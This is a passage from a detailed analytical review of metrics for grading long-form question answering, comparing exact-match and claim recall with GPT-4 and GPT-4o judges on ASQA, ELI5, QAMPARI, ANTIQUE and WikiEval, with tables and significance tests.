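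Claim recall handles paraphrase better, but it can penalise a good answer for making different points from the reference. One of the researchers' worked examples, on the difference between Shia and Sunni Islam, includes the claim that the Prophet Muhammad died in 632 A.D. An answer could explain the difference well without giving the year. Gao, Yen and their co-authors acknowledge that the claims may not cover all possible answers.

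The reference can also be wrong. One ELI5 question in the same paper asks how we can tell whether a sound comes from in front of us or behind us. The Reddit answer describes differences in loudness and timing between the two ears, and says that we can't tell when the sound is exactly in front or behind. The three claims repeat these points. But people often can tell, largely because the outer ear changes a sound differently depending on its direction. An answer that explained only this would support none of the three claims and score 0, while a copy of the Reddit answer would score 100%.

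ASQA's lists have a milder version of this problem. People who wrote answers without seeing the list covered only about half of the listed readings, according to both exact match and the human check. Yet their answers won 74% of the available points in the comparisons of overall impression, second only to answers by people who had the list. Some of the readings they left out probably mattered to few people.

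### Bad answers with high scores

Stelmakh and colleagues print several faulty T5 answers, two of which would earn undeserved credit from exact match. One answers a question about who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida. The correct answers are Rick Kriseman for 2013 and 2017 and Bill Foster for 2009. T5 wrote that Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election. It also wrote that Rick Baker won in 2017, then that Kriseman beat Baker that year. Exact match would give credit for two of the three readings of the question because the answer contains "Kriseman", even though it contradicts itself about 2017 and never mentions 2013.

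The other question asks when "under God" entered the Pledge of Allegiance, the American oath to the flag. T5 wrote a short history of the pledge, which mentions that the wording last changed on June 14, 1954. That date is the listed answer to two of the question's five readings, so T5's response scores 40%, even though it never mentions the phrase "under God".

All three metrics also miss added errors, because they measure only recall. An answer that makes every listed point and ten false ones gets full marks. Measuring only recall also favours long answers, which have more chances to include a listed item. In ASQA, the top retrieved passage beat all three versions of T5 on exact match, but it was nearly 200 words long, while the T5 answers were 60 to 70. Human raters also found that the passage covered more readings of the question. But their overall impression of it was slightly worse than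 that of the one-passage T5, which it beat by 11 points on exact match.

In its own test of shortcuts, ALCE similarly found that copying the top search result unedited scored 35.1 on ASQA, not far below the 40.4 for answers that ChatGPT wrote from five passages. The copied text did much worse on ALCE's separate fluency score, getting 20.8 compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT's answers.

To discourage padding, Stelmakh and colleagues combine Disambig-F1 with ROUGE-L, which falls as an answer adds words that the reference lacks:

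$$\text{DR} = \sqrt{\text{Disambig-F1} \times \text{ROUGE-L}}$$

The correlation with overall impression was 0.95 for DR and 0.93 for Disambig-F1 alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. ROUGE-L penalises true additions as heavily as false ones.

### The coarse scale

Claim recall checks each ELI5 answer against three claims, so an answer can score only 0, 33%, 67% or 100%. ChatGPT averaged 12%, so at least 64% of its answers scored 0, since every other answer scored 33% or more. Claim recall can't rank the answers that scored 0 against one another, although some are surely better than others.

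One wrong verdict from TRUE also moves an answer's score by 33 points. If TRUE is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, all three verdicts will be right for only about half of answers ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Averaging over 1,000 questions removes most random noise, but it doesn't correct the bias if TRUE marks claims as missing too often. ASQA has a similar problem on questions with only two readings, where the possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%.

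### The mailing-list question

A third dataset in ALCE asks for lists. In *QAMPARI* (2022), Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues collected questions that have at least five correct answers each, and 13 on average. Huang and colleagues used it to study whether models know how good their answers are, and they give this example:

- **Question:** "What are some notables mailing list softwares?"
- **Reference list:** Dada Mail, Discourse, GNU Mailman, GroupServer, LISTSERV, Majordomo, Organic Groups Mailing List, Sympa.
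- **Model's answer:** Mailchimp, Constant Contact, Campaign Monitor, AWeber, GetResponse, MailPoet, Sendinblue, MailerLite, Klaviyo, ConvertKit.

The model scored 0 because none of the ten products it named is on the list. The score is a list F1, which combines precision and recall over list items instead of words and counts recall as 100% once five items are right. Unlike exact-match recall, it also penalises wrong items, but both metrics count an item as right only if it matches the list.

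The score of zero is arguably fair. The listed programs mostly run discussion lists, in which a message from one member goes to all the others, while Mailchimp and its competitors mainly send newsletters and advertising from one sender to many people. The model's answer would be little help to someone who wanted to set up a discussion group.

But the question doesn't specify a kind of software, and many people would call Mailchimp software for mailing lists. The categories also overlap, since Dada Mail can send newsletters too. Amouyal and colleagues built some of their questions from Wikipedia tables titled "List of…", and the wording of this question suggests that it is one of them. Their human checkers confirmed that Wikipedia supported 96.6% of the listed answers, but this doesn't show that unlisted answers are wrong. The researchers acknowledge that Wikipedia may contain more correct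 answers, and they added some by hand for part of the dataset.

The zero is therefore too harsh a grade for the answer, even though nothing matched. When Huang and colleagues sampled more answers, the model named nearly the same products each time, so they put its confidence at 97.8% and, given the zero, classed the case as overconfidence. If the answer deserved partial credit, the model was less overconfident than it appears.

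Another of their examples contains a real alias error. Asked for the cities and municipalities of Basilan, a province of the Philippines, a model named seven places and scored 83.3%. That score requires exactly five matches, so "Isabela" must have been marked wrong because the list has "Isabela City". If it had been counted as correct, the score would have been 92.3%.

### Where these metrics work well

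List matching works better when the set of right answers is closed and their names are standard. When asked about Tarlac, another Philippine province, a model named ten places, all of them on the list, and scored 100%. The list wasn't missing any plausible answers, as the one for the mailing-list software may have been. Many ASQA questions are like this once their interpretations are fixed, because the short answers are names and dates. This may be why Xian and colleagues found that exact match could rival GPT-4o on ASQA.

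Both metrics also take little compute. Exact match needs no model, and anyone can check which strings it found. Claim recall needs a language model to write the claims, but only once per question, and the same claims can be used to score every system. If the lists and the checker stay fixed, an answer gets the same score each time. LLM judges are less steady. Xian and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores changed with prompt length and that LLM judges tended to favour their own answers.

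A confident tone or polished prose doesn't raise an exact-match score, and the tricks that inflate ROUGE-L mostly don't work on exact match or claim recall. Repeating an ASQA question eight times scored 15.3 on ROUGE-L but only 1.2 on exact match. On ELI5, copying the top search result scored 19.1 on ROUGE-L, close to ChatGPT's 20.6, but its claim recall was 3.0%, compared with ChatGPT's 12.0%.

A stronger language model can replace TRUE as the checker, and more claims per question would give claim recall a finer scale. Neither change would raise the score of the correct answer about the outer ear, because the claims would still come from a Reddit answer that got the facts wrong.

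## GPT-4 against both recall metrics: the 2024 study on ASQA and ELI5

Gao, Yen and their co-authors never compared claim recall with human scores for correctness, and the ASQA team's human check covered only 45 questions. Huang and colleagues compared both recall metrics and GPT-4 with the same human raters, answer by answer. The comparison takes up one small table and a few charts in an appendix, because the paper is mainly about something else.

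### Why a paper on confidence needed a judge

The paper tests how well language models can judge the quality of their own answers. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that 80% of the short answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A long answer can be partly right, so the study measured how confident a model is that its answer is, say, 60% correct. It did this either by having the model grade its own answer ten times, or by having it answer the question ten times and measuring how closely the other answers agreed with the first.

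Both methods compare a model's confidence with a correctness score. The main experiments used four models and 500 questions each from ASQA and ELI5, for a total of 4,000 answers, and a bad correctness score would have distorted the results for all of them. For example, a model might be 60% confident in an ELI5 answer that people would also score at 60%. If the answer makes none of the three points taken from the Reddit answer, claim recall gives it 0 and the model looks badly overconfident.

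Huang and colleagues ruled out ROUGE because of its known problems with long answers. In early trials, they also found that Disambig-F1 correlated poorly with the quality of answers that models wrote from memory, though they give no figures. They chose GPT-4, but don't say which version, and used the human comparison to check that choice.

### How the annotators and GPT-4 scored the answers

Three annotators scored 75 answers from each dataset using written criteria for the task. They could search the web and saw a reference answer, which they were to treat as a guide and not as the only right answer. The human score is the average of their three scores.

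GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 to 5, which the researchers then converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Its prompt contained:

- an instruction to grade a "student's answer" for accuracy and relevance, using both its own knowledge and the reference answer
- a warning that the reference is not the only correct response
- a rubric for the dataset
- examples of the best, worst and intermediate answers, each with a score and the reason for it
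- the question, the reference answer and the answer to grade.

The prompt calls for the score before the explanation, so GPT-4 could choose a number without first writing out its reasoning.

The two rubrics reward different things. In shortened form, they are:

| Score | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fully resolves the ambiguity, and every fact is accurate and relevant | Accurate and very clear, and also captivating and memorable |
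| 4 | Handles the ambiguity well, with a minor oversight or error | Accurate, clear and engaging, with a little room for improvement |
| 3 | Tries to address the ambiguity, and most facts are right | Mostly accurate, but may lack detail or leave hard terms unexplained |
| 2 | Doesn't fully explore the ambiguity, and about half the facts are right | On topic, but confusing or partly wrong |
| 1 | Misses the main point, and most facts are wrong | Barely answers the question, with serious errors |
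| 0 | Off topic or entirely wrong | Off topic or entirely wrong |

In early trials, GPT-4 graded each ASQA and ELI5 answer three times, in case its scores varied. They varied so little that the main experiments used a single grade per answer. The small variation shows that GPT-4 graded consistently, but its grades could still be wrong.

A few published ASQA examples show how GPT-4 used the scale. One question asks for the three types of enzymes in digestion, and the reference describes four. GPT-4 gave full marks to a model that named three of them, although a metric based on recall of all four would have given it 75%. It gave 80% to another model that correctly named the actor who plays Charlie in a television comedy. A third model gave the right title for a singer's new album but dated it to 2022 instead of 2018, the year in the reference, and GPT-4 gave it 0.

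### The results

| Dataset | Metric | Pearson correlation with the human score | MAE, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Exact-match recall | 0.478 | 43.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4 | 0.762 | 12.9 |
| ELI5 | Claim recall | 0.429 | 52.0 |
| ELI5 | GPT-4 | 0.715 | 9.1 |

GPT-4 agreed with the annotators more closely than the recall metrics did, on both datasets and by both measures. The recall metrics were still somewhat informative, since a correlation above 0.4 is well above zero for a sample of this size.

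These correlations can be turned into a rough pairwise accuracy. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a metric with correlation $r$ puts this share of answer pairs in the same order as people do:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

On ASQA, this gives 78% for GPT-4 and 66% for exact match. On ELI5, it gives 75% for GPT-4 and 64% for claim recall. The figures for the recall metrics are rough because these metrics give many answers the same score.

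The choice of metric greatly affected the paper's main subject, how well a model's confidence tracks the quality of its answers. If a model's confidence had followed the annotators' average perfectly on these ASQA answers, it would have had a correlation of 0.76 with GPT-4's scores but only 0.48 with exact match. The best of the four models reached 0.58 on ASQA against GPT-4's scores, so a model that judged its own answers perfectly could have looked worse under exact match than this model did under GPT-4's scoring.

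### How well the annotators agreed

Huang and colleagues also report how well each pair of annotators agreed. The MAE is again in points out of 100.

| Annotators | ASQA: correlation | ASQA: kappa | ASQA: MAE | ELI5: correlation | ELI5: kappa | ELI5: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 8 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 12 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 15 | 0.42 | −0.02 | 14 |

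The kappa of −0.02 means that annotators 2 and 3 gave ELI5 answers the same score no more often than chance would predict. This makes their disagreement look worse than it was, because Cohen's kappa in its usual form treats a 3 and a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 0 and a 5. The two annotators often gave different scores, but seldom very different ones. Their scores differed by 14 points on average, which is less than one step on the six-point scale, and had a correlation of 0.42.

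The correlations are clearly lower on ELI5 than on ASQA, while the average distances are almost the same. This is probably because the ELI5 scores were closer together, so disagreements of the same size changed the ranking more. The narrower spread may also explain why GPT-4 had both a lower MAE and a lower correlation on ELI5 than on ASQA.

It is tempting to compare GPT-4's 0.715 on ELI5 with the annotators' correlations with one another, which average 0.56, and conclude that GPT-4 beat the humans. But GPT-4's figure is a correlation with the average of three people, which is an easier target than any one of them. The published figures are enough to correct for this. If the three annotators' scores were equally spread out, the average correlation between GPT-4 and a single annotator is

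$$\bar{r}_{\text{one}} = r_{\text{avg}} \sqrt{\frac{1 + 2\bar{r}}{3}}$$

where $r_{\text{avg}}$ is GPT-4's correlation with the three-person average and $\bar{r}$ is the annotators' average correlation with one another. The same formula works for the recall metrics.

| Average correlation with one annotator | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
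| Recall metric (estimate) | 0.44 | 0.36 |

On ASQA, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators slightly less than they agreed with each other. Its agreement was about the same as that of annotator 3, whose correlation with each of the others was 0.72. On ELI5, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other. With 75 answers, neither difference means much. GPT-4 was therefore roughly as good as another annotator, at least for ranking answers.

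The averaging doesn't explain GPT-4's lead over the recall metrics. GPT-4 and the recall metrics were compared against the same easier target, and correcting for it lowers all the correlations on a dataset by the same proportion.

### Where the large errors come from

The recall metrics look far worse by MAE than by correlation. On ELI5, claim recall's error was almost six times GPT-4's. Much of this difference comes from claim recall's scoring scale.

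Claim recall had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, so it ordered the answers somewhat better than chance, but its scores were far too low. Its MAE was 52.0, which is larger than the error of a metric that gives every answer 0.5. Human scores lie between 0 and 1, so that metric could never be more than 50 points off.

Other data point the same way. ALCE includes recall scores for the same four models, or close versions of them, that Huang and colleagues studied. The table sets those scores beside GPT-4's average grades from the calibration study, all out of 100:

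| Model | ASQA: exact match | ASQA: GPT-4 | ELI5: claim recall | ELI5: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 31.9 | 50.8 | 10.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 35.2 | 51.3 | 13.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 41.5 | 59.4 | 12.8 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.3 | 72.6 | 18.6 | 63.0 |
| **Average** | **36.7** | **58.5** | **13.7** | **57.9** |

This comparison is rough because the answers differ and, in ALCE, the Vicuna and Llama models had retrieved passages to work from. On ELI5, claim recall averages 44 points below GPT-4's grades, which were close to the annotators' scores. A constant gap of that size would account for most of the 52-point error. The helpfulness ratings that Gao and colleagues collected show a similar gap, at about 64 on a 0-to-100 scale for ELI5 answers whose claim recall was 10 to 12.

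On ASQA, exact match scores average 22 points below GPT-4's grades, which accounts for about half of exact match's 43-point error. The rest probably comes from answers it misjudged and from its coarse scale. On a question with two readings, exact match can only give 0, 50 or 100, so its score for an answer that people score at 75 will be at least 25 points off.

A constant gap is easy to remove. Suppose people score three answers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and claim recall scores them 0, 0 and 0.33. Claim recall's MAE is then 0.52, as in the study. Replacing each claim-recall score $m$ with $0.55 + 0.75m$ gives 0.55, 0.55 and 0.80, which lowers the MAE to 0.03 but leaves the correlation with the human scores at 0.94.

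The real scores would not improve as much, because the real correlation is only 0.43. The best straight-line rescaling leaves a typical error (the root mean square, which gives large errors more weight than MAE does) of

$$\sigma \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human scores. That standard deviation is also the typical error of a metric that gives every answer the human average. Rescaled claim recall would have an error only 10% smaller than that constant, and exact match 12% smaller. GPT-4, rescaled in the same way, would have an error 30% smaller on ELI5 and 35% smaller on ASQA.

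Rescaling would therefore make GPT-4's lead much smaller, though it would still be better than the recall metrics. By the published MAE, their errors were 3.3 times GPT-4's on ASQA and 5.7 times on ELI5. After rescaling, they would be about 1.4 and 1.3 times as large.

The uncorrected errors mattered for the calibration study because some of its measures depend on the scale of the scores. One measure tests whether a model can pick out its own answers that score at least 0.8. Under claim recall, an ELI5 answer would have had to make all three points to reach 0.8, and few would have done so. Researchers would first have needed human scores to rescale claim recall before using it this way.

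Claim recall's coarse scale also lowers its correlation with human scores, and rescaling can't fix that. A metric that perfectly separated the best 30% of answers from the rest, but gave every answer in each group the same score, would have a correlation of only about 0.76 with human scores that follow a bell curve. Claim recall gives most answers 0, so some of its shortfall comes from how few different scores it gives, not from errors about which claims an answer supports.

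### How much 75 answers can establish

Correlations from 75 answers are imprecise. The standard way to put a 95% interval around a Pearson correlation is the Fisher transformation, which converts $r$ to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly constant, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts back:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With $n = 75$, the margin on the transformed scale is 0.23.

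| Dataset | Recall metric | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| ELI5 | 0.22 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.81 |

The data are compatible with exact match being a poor guide to quality (0.28) or a fairly good one (0.64). The two ASQA intervals just miss each other and the two ELI5 intervals overlap slightly, but this difference doesn't show that GPT-4's lead is real on ASQA and doubtful on ELI5.

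GPT-4 and the recall metric scored the same 75 answers and were compared with the same human scores, so the right test is of the difference between their correlations. Separate intervals treat the two correlations as if they came from different samples. If the 75 answers happen to be unusually easy to rank, both correlations will probably be too high, and subtracting one from the other removes much of this shared error.

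Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, proposed Williams' test for this purpose, at a time when research on machine translation metrics generally did without significance tests. The test uses three correlations: each metric's correlation with people, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the two metrics' correlation with each other, $r_{12}$. It computes

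$$t = (r_1 - r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_1+r_2)^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

where $K = 1 - r_1^2 - r_2^2 - r_{12}^2 + 2r_1r_2r_{12}$, and compares the result with a $t$-distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom.

Huang and colleagues do not report how well GPT-4's scores correlated with the recall scores. However, the other two correlations limit the values this one can take, so it's possible to run the test across that whole range. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two metrics were really equally good.

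| Correlation between GPT-4 and the recall metric | p-value, ASQA | p-value, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible (−0.20 on ASQA, −0.32 on ELI5) | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

GPT-4's lead is significant at the 5% level on both datasets, whatever the missing correlation was. That correlation was probably positive, since both metrics correlated somewhat with the human scores, so the lower rows are more realistic.

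A lead of this size would not always be statistically significant. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026), one LLM judge had a correlation of 0.309 with a human rater, compared with 0.015 for BLEU, an overlap metric. That gap is about as wide as GPT-4's lead over the recall metrics, but with only 40 dialogues and weaker correlations, its p-value was 0.179.

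Both the Fisher interval and Williams' test assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Claim recall, with its four possible values and its many zeros, is nothing like one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, recommend methods that do not need this assumption. One is a permutation test, which here would work like this:

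1. Put the two metrics' scores on a common scale.
2. For each answer, toss a coin, and on heads swap the two metrics' scores.
3. Compute the gap between the two correlations with the human scores.
4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often the gap is larger than the real one.

If the metrics were equally good, randomly swapping their scores would often produce a gap as large as the real one. In the team's simulations, the permutation test detected real differences more often than Williams' test did. It requires every individual score, so the published averages are not enough to run it.

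None of these tests can correct for how the researchers chose the 75 answers, and the researchers do not report how many came from each model. GPT-4's average grades for the four models ranged from 51 to 73 on ASQA. If the sample mixed models, part of the 0.76 correlation may come from telling GPT-3.5's answers apart from Vicuna's, and the correlation within one model's answers could be lower. This matters less on ELI5, where the averages ranged only from 53 to 63. If several of the answers were to the same question, the sample would also contain less independent information than 75 answers to different questions, and the true p-values would be higher.

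The paper also gives no information about the annotators except that there were three. Experts and crowdworkers look for different things in ELI5 answers, so three other annotators might have agreed with GPT-4 more or less than these did.

### Whether the test favoured GPT-4

GPT-4 had a large advantage in this comparison because its prompt contained the annotators' scoring criteria, along with graded examples of how to apply them. The recall metrics don't use these criteria and measure something narrower. The ASQA rubric deducts marks for wrong facts, whereas exact match checks only for the listed short answers. On ELI5, an answer must be captivating and memorable to earn a 5, but claim recall doesn't measure style. Even a flawless version of claim recall would therefore disagree with the annotators about a complete but dull answer.

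On this view, the study shows that GPT-4 can apply a rubric much as people do, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is better at checking whether an answer covers the right facts. When Stelmakh and colleagues asked people that narrower question, exact match ranked all six sources of answers correctly. Exact match would probably have done better in the 2024 study too if the annotators had counted the readings that each answer covered.

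The objection is stronger for ELI5 than for ASQA, because the ELI5 rubric includes clarity and charm, which claim recall was never meant to measure. In ALCE, Gao and colleagues use exact match to measure correctness, which they define as whether an answer is accurate and covers all aspects of interest. The ASQA rubric asks for nearly the same thing, so a correlation of only 0.48 with those scores is a real weakness in exact match.

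GPT-4's lead over the recall metrics was nearly the same on both datasets, at 0.28 on ASQA and 0.29 on ELI5. If the mismatch between rubric and metric were the main reason for this lead, the lead should be larger on ELI5, where the mismatch is greater. This suggests that the mismatch doesn't fully explain the lead, but the evidence is weak because the two recall metrics also work differently.

How much the objection matters also depends on what the score is for. Huang and colleagues wanted a single number for the quality of an answer as their rubrics define it, and a judge that can follow written criteria has a real advantage for that purpose. The ELI5 result is less useful to someone who wants to know only whether an answer is factually right, because one score combines accuracy with clarity. GPT-4 could have matched the annotators well on clarity and less well on facts, and readers could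 not tell from the published figures.

GPT-4 and the annotators may also have agreed more because they read the same reference answer. ELI5's references contain mistakes, which could have misled both in the same way. The annotators could catch some of these mistakes by searching the web, but GPT-4 could only check the reference against its own knowledge.

The study tested GPT-4 with the rubric, the graded examples and the reference together, so it can't show how much each one helped. A different prompt might well give a different result. Xian and colleagues later found that exact match could rival GPT-4o on ASQA, the dataset where GPT-4 had the stronger correlation in this study.

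### The dataset that kept string matching

For QAMPARI, whose answers are lists of names, the researchers judged a score based on string matching more suitable than GPT-4. They used list F1, the metric on which the mailing-list answer scored zero. They report no comparison with human scores to support this choice.

They wrote a QAMPARI rubric, with up to three points for accuracy and two for completeness, so they could have asked GPT-4 to grade the lists. Much of the grading would have been checking names against the reference list, which string matching already does.

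The study used GPT-4 to grade news summaries, its fourth task, without a new human check because earlier research had found that GPT-4 agreed with people on summarisation. It tested GPT-4's scores directly against human ratings only on ASQA and ELI5, two of its four tasks.

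## When exact match rivals GPT-4o: the 2025 study on three datasets

In the 2024 study, GPT-4's scores for ASQA answers correlated at 0.76 with human scores, compared with 0.48 for exact match. A year later, Xian and colleagues compared GPT-4o with exact match on the same dataset, using more than four times as many rated answers, and found that the two matched human scores almost equally well. They also tested two datasets with other kinds of questions, and on one of them ROUGE-L did about as well as GPT-4o.

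### What the study compared

Seven models wrote the answers: GPT-3.5 and six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. People rated 2,079 of these answers:

- 343 answers to 50 questions from ASQA
- 1,386 answers to 200 questions from ANTIQUE, a collection of open questions that users asked on Yahoo! Answers
- 350 answers to 50 questions from WikiEval, which asks for facts from Wikipedia pages.

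The raters saw a reference answer beside each generated one. They scored correctness, meaning freedom from factual errors, and informativeness, meaning enough relevant detail without redundancy. The study collected 4,158 ratings, exactly two per answer, so one person seems to have rated each answer on both criteria. The study reports neither the level of agreement between raters nor how the team combined the two ratings into the single human score needed to calculate a correlation.

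GPT-4o judged the answers with a plain prompt and with a fine-grained one. The prompt that the paper prints in full asks for one to five stars for accuracy and the same for informativeness, describes what each number of stars means, and tells the judge to write a short explanation before scoring. (The paper calls the judge GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4o in others, but the same scores appear under both names.)

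### The results, and a puzzling row of averages

Xian and colleagues report a correlation for each of the seven answering models and a row labelled "Average". For many metrics, that row differs from the mean of the seven correlations. The table shows the published figures and the actual means.

| Dataset | Metric | Published Spearman | Published Kendall | Mean Spearman | Mean Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
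| ASQA | Exact match | 0.414 | 0.349 | 0.429 | 0.364 |
| ASQA | GPT-4o, plain | 0.420 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.314 |
| ASQA | GPT-4o, fine-grained | 0.550 | 0.449 | 0.549 | 0.449 |
| ASQA | ROUGE-L | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.178 | 0.128 |
| ANTIQUE | GPT-4o, plain | 0.830 | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.521 |
| ANTIQUE | GPT-4o, fine-grained | 0.852 | 0.756 | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| ANTIQUE | ROUGE-L | −0.079 | −0.059 | 0.057 | 0.039 |
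| ANTIQUE | BERTScore | −0.244 | −0.172 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| WikiEval | GPT-4o, plain | 0.514 | 0.439 | 0.479 | 0.413 |
| WikiEval | GPT-4o, fine-grained | 0.490 | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.404 |
| WikiEval | ROUGE-L | 0.558 | 0.434 | 0.567 | 0.444 |
| WikiEval | BERTScore | 0.555 | 0.426 | 0.562 | 0.439 |

The gap is widest on ANTIQUE. Fine-grained GPT-4o's published correlation of 0.852 is higher than its best correlation for any single model, 0.839. BERTScore's published −0.244 is lower than the lowest of its seven single-model correlations, −0.098. Neither published figure can be an average of the single-model correlations, however weighted, because an average must fall within the range of its inputs.

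The most likely explanation is that the row gives pooled correlations, which can fall outside the range of the within-system ones. The team reports measuring correlation "across the entire dataset". Pooling would raise GPT-4o's correlation if GPT-4o could tell the strong models from the weak ones, and it would lower BERTScore's if people preferred the models whose answers looked least like the Yahoo! references. The team may instead have averaged the seven models' scores for each question and then correlated those averages, which would at least explain the label.

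Exact match rivals plain GPT-4o on ASQA either way. Their Spearman correlations are within 0.03 of each other, and exact match is slightly ahead by Kendall. When each model's answers are analyzed separately, exact match has the higher Spearman correlation for five of the seven models and GPT-4o for two. Each comparison uses only about 49 answers, so the individual results are very noisy. Fine-grained GPT-4o beat exact match for six of the seven models. The other LLM judges, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0, had published Spearman correlations of 0.330 and 0.324, both below exact match.

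The choice between the two columns matters more on ANTIQUE. A developer who wants to find one system's bad answers can expect about 0.71 from fine-grained GPT-4o, not 0.85. ROUGE-L is nearly useless in both columns.

Even 0.71 would be a strong result for open questions, and 0.85 requires fairly consistent raters. Because a rater's reliability limits how well any metric can correlate with their scores, 0.85 implies a reliability of at least 0.73. The three annotators who scored ELI5 answers in 2024 had an average correlation of only 0.56 with one another. Perhaps the ANTIQUE answers varied more in quality, which would make them easier to rank. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that LLM judges correlated better with people on the qualities that people agreed about more, so consistent raters would also help explain GPT-4o's success. But the three-dataset study would need a second rater to score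 the same answers to show that its raters were consistent.

### Why ROUGE-L worked on WikiEval

ROUGE-L's published Spearman correlation on WikiEval was 0.558, higher than that of GPT-4o with either prompt. By Kendall correlation, all three are within 0.01 of one another, with plain GPT-4o first. The comparison rests on 350 answers to only 50 questions, so it is best read as a tie.

A tie is still surprising, because exact match did little better than guessing on ELI5. Xian and colleagues attribute it to the questions, which ask for facts and have closed answers. A correct answer about a Wikipedia topic has to repeat many of the names, dates and terms in the reference. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions that need local knowledge, has a similar result. Its team compared whole systems on text questions and found that overlap metrics such as ROUGE-L correlated above 0.85 with human judgments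 of correctness, which they attributed to the many names in the answers. On individual answers, though, LLM judges consistently did better than the overlap metrics.

ROUGE-L can therefore work for long answers when the reference determines most of the important words. But a developer would need some human ratings to know whether a new set of questions is more like WikiEval or ANTIQUE.

### How the prompt changed the judge's scores

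GPT-4o's scores for ASQA answers clustered around 3, while people's clustered around 5. Xian and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may be stricter than people. How much stricter is hard to tell because the scale is unclear. The printed prompt allows at most five stars per criterion, so a 5 could be full marks. But average scores in another of the study's experiments reach 8.66, which suggests that the team sometimes added the two star ratings. A 5 would then be out of 10, which is more believable for small models answering ambiguous questions.

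The short prompt produced noticeably more scores above 4 than the normal and long prompts did. A pass mark chosen with one prompt may therefore be too easy or too hard with another, even if the ranking of answers barely changes. The prompt also affects how lenient newer judges are. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten recent models whether answers to difficult exam questions matched the known correct answer. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the prompt usually made little difference to their accuracy. But with detailed prompts, the share of their errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points.

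Xian and colleagues also divided the judge's prompt into four parts: the task, a description of the dataset, the output format and the scoring criteria. They tried nine versions that left out, shortened or reordered these parts. They report the results as changes in Kendall correlation and don't name the dataset, but the starting figures match those of plain GPT-4o on WikiEval.

| Prompt | Published average change |
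|---|---|
| All four parts, in five different orders | +0.095 to +0.124 |
| Shortened criteria | +0.082 |
| No dataset description | +0.077 |
| No task description | +0.057 |
| No criteria | +0.055 |

Leaving out the criteria lowered the average by 0.07 compared with the same prompt that included them. Changing only the order of the parts moved the average by up to 0.03. The order mattered more for some answering models, such as GPT-3.5, where the figure ranged from 0.12 to 0.28. No order was best for all seven models, though with 50 answers per model, some of that variation is probably chance.

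These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results, and they could be either changes in correlation or the correlations themselves. If they are changes, the best prompt raised GPT-4o's correlation on WikiEval from 0.44 to about 0.56, well above the 0.43 published for the fine-grained prompt, and GPT-4o would clearly beat ROUGE-L on this dataset. If they are correlations, all nine prompts did far worse than the plain one, and Claude 3.5, at −0.16 in the same table, tended to rank answers in the opposite order to people. The first reading is more plausible and matches the paper's description. It would also mean that the tie on WikiEval was due to a poor choice of prompt.

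### Temperature and rank changes

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks words. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers from ten models (the original seven plus GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0) at four temperatures from 0 to 1. On ASQA, the ranking was the same at all four. On WikiEval, GPT-4o's own answers ranked fourth at temperature 0, sixth at 0.3, and second at 0.7 and 1.0.

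The rank changes look dramatic, but none of the score changes behind them exceeded 0.4 points. On WikiEval, the models in second to seventh place at temperature 0 were within 0.4 points of each other, so a small shift could reorder them. On ASQA, the averages ranged from 3.03 to 8.66. The team also collected ten times as many ASQA answers. If it used all of them here, random variation in each ASQA average would be about a third as large.

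Setting the temperature to 0 would make the WikiEval ranking repeatable, but not more accurate, because 50 questions are too few to reliably rank six models with such similar scores. At temperature 0, GLM-4-9B, a small open model, even ranks ahead of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o.

### Length, rare words and self-preference

Xian and colleagues contradict themselves about length, writing in the introduction that LLM-based methods show no significant length bias and in the conclusion that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers.

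The researchers sorted the answers into five equal groups by length. On ANTIQUE, scores rose with length, and they rose more steeply for the LLM judges than for people. Longer answers may really be better, so only the increase beyond that in human scores counts as bias. On ASQA and WikiEval, Claude 3.5's scores also rose with length. GPT-4o's average stayed about the same on those two datasets, but its lowest scores went up because, unlike the human raters, it seldom gave long answers very low scores. ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to give longer answers lower scores.

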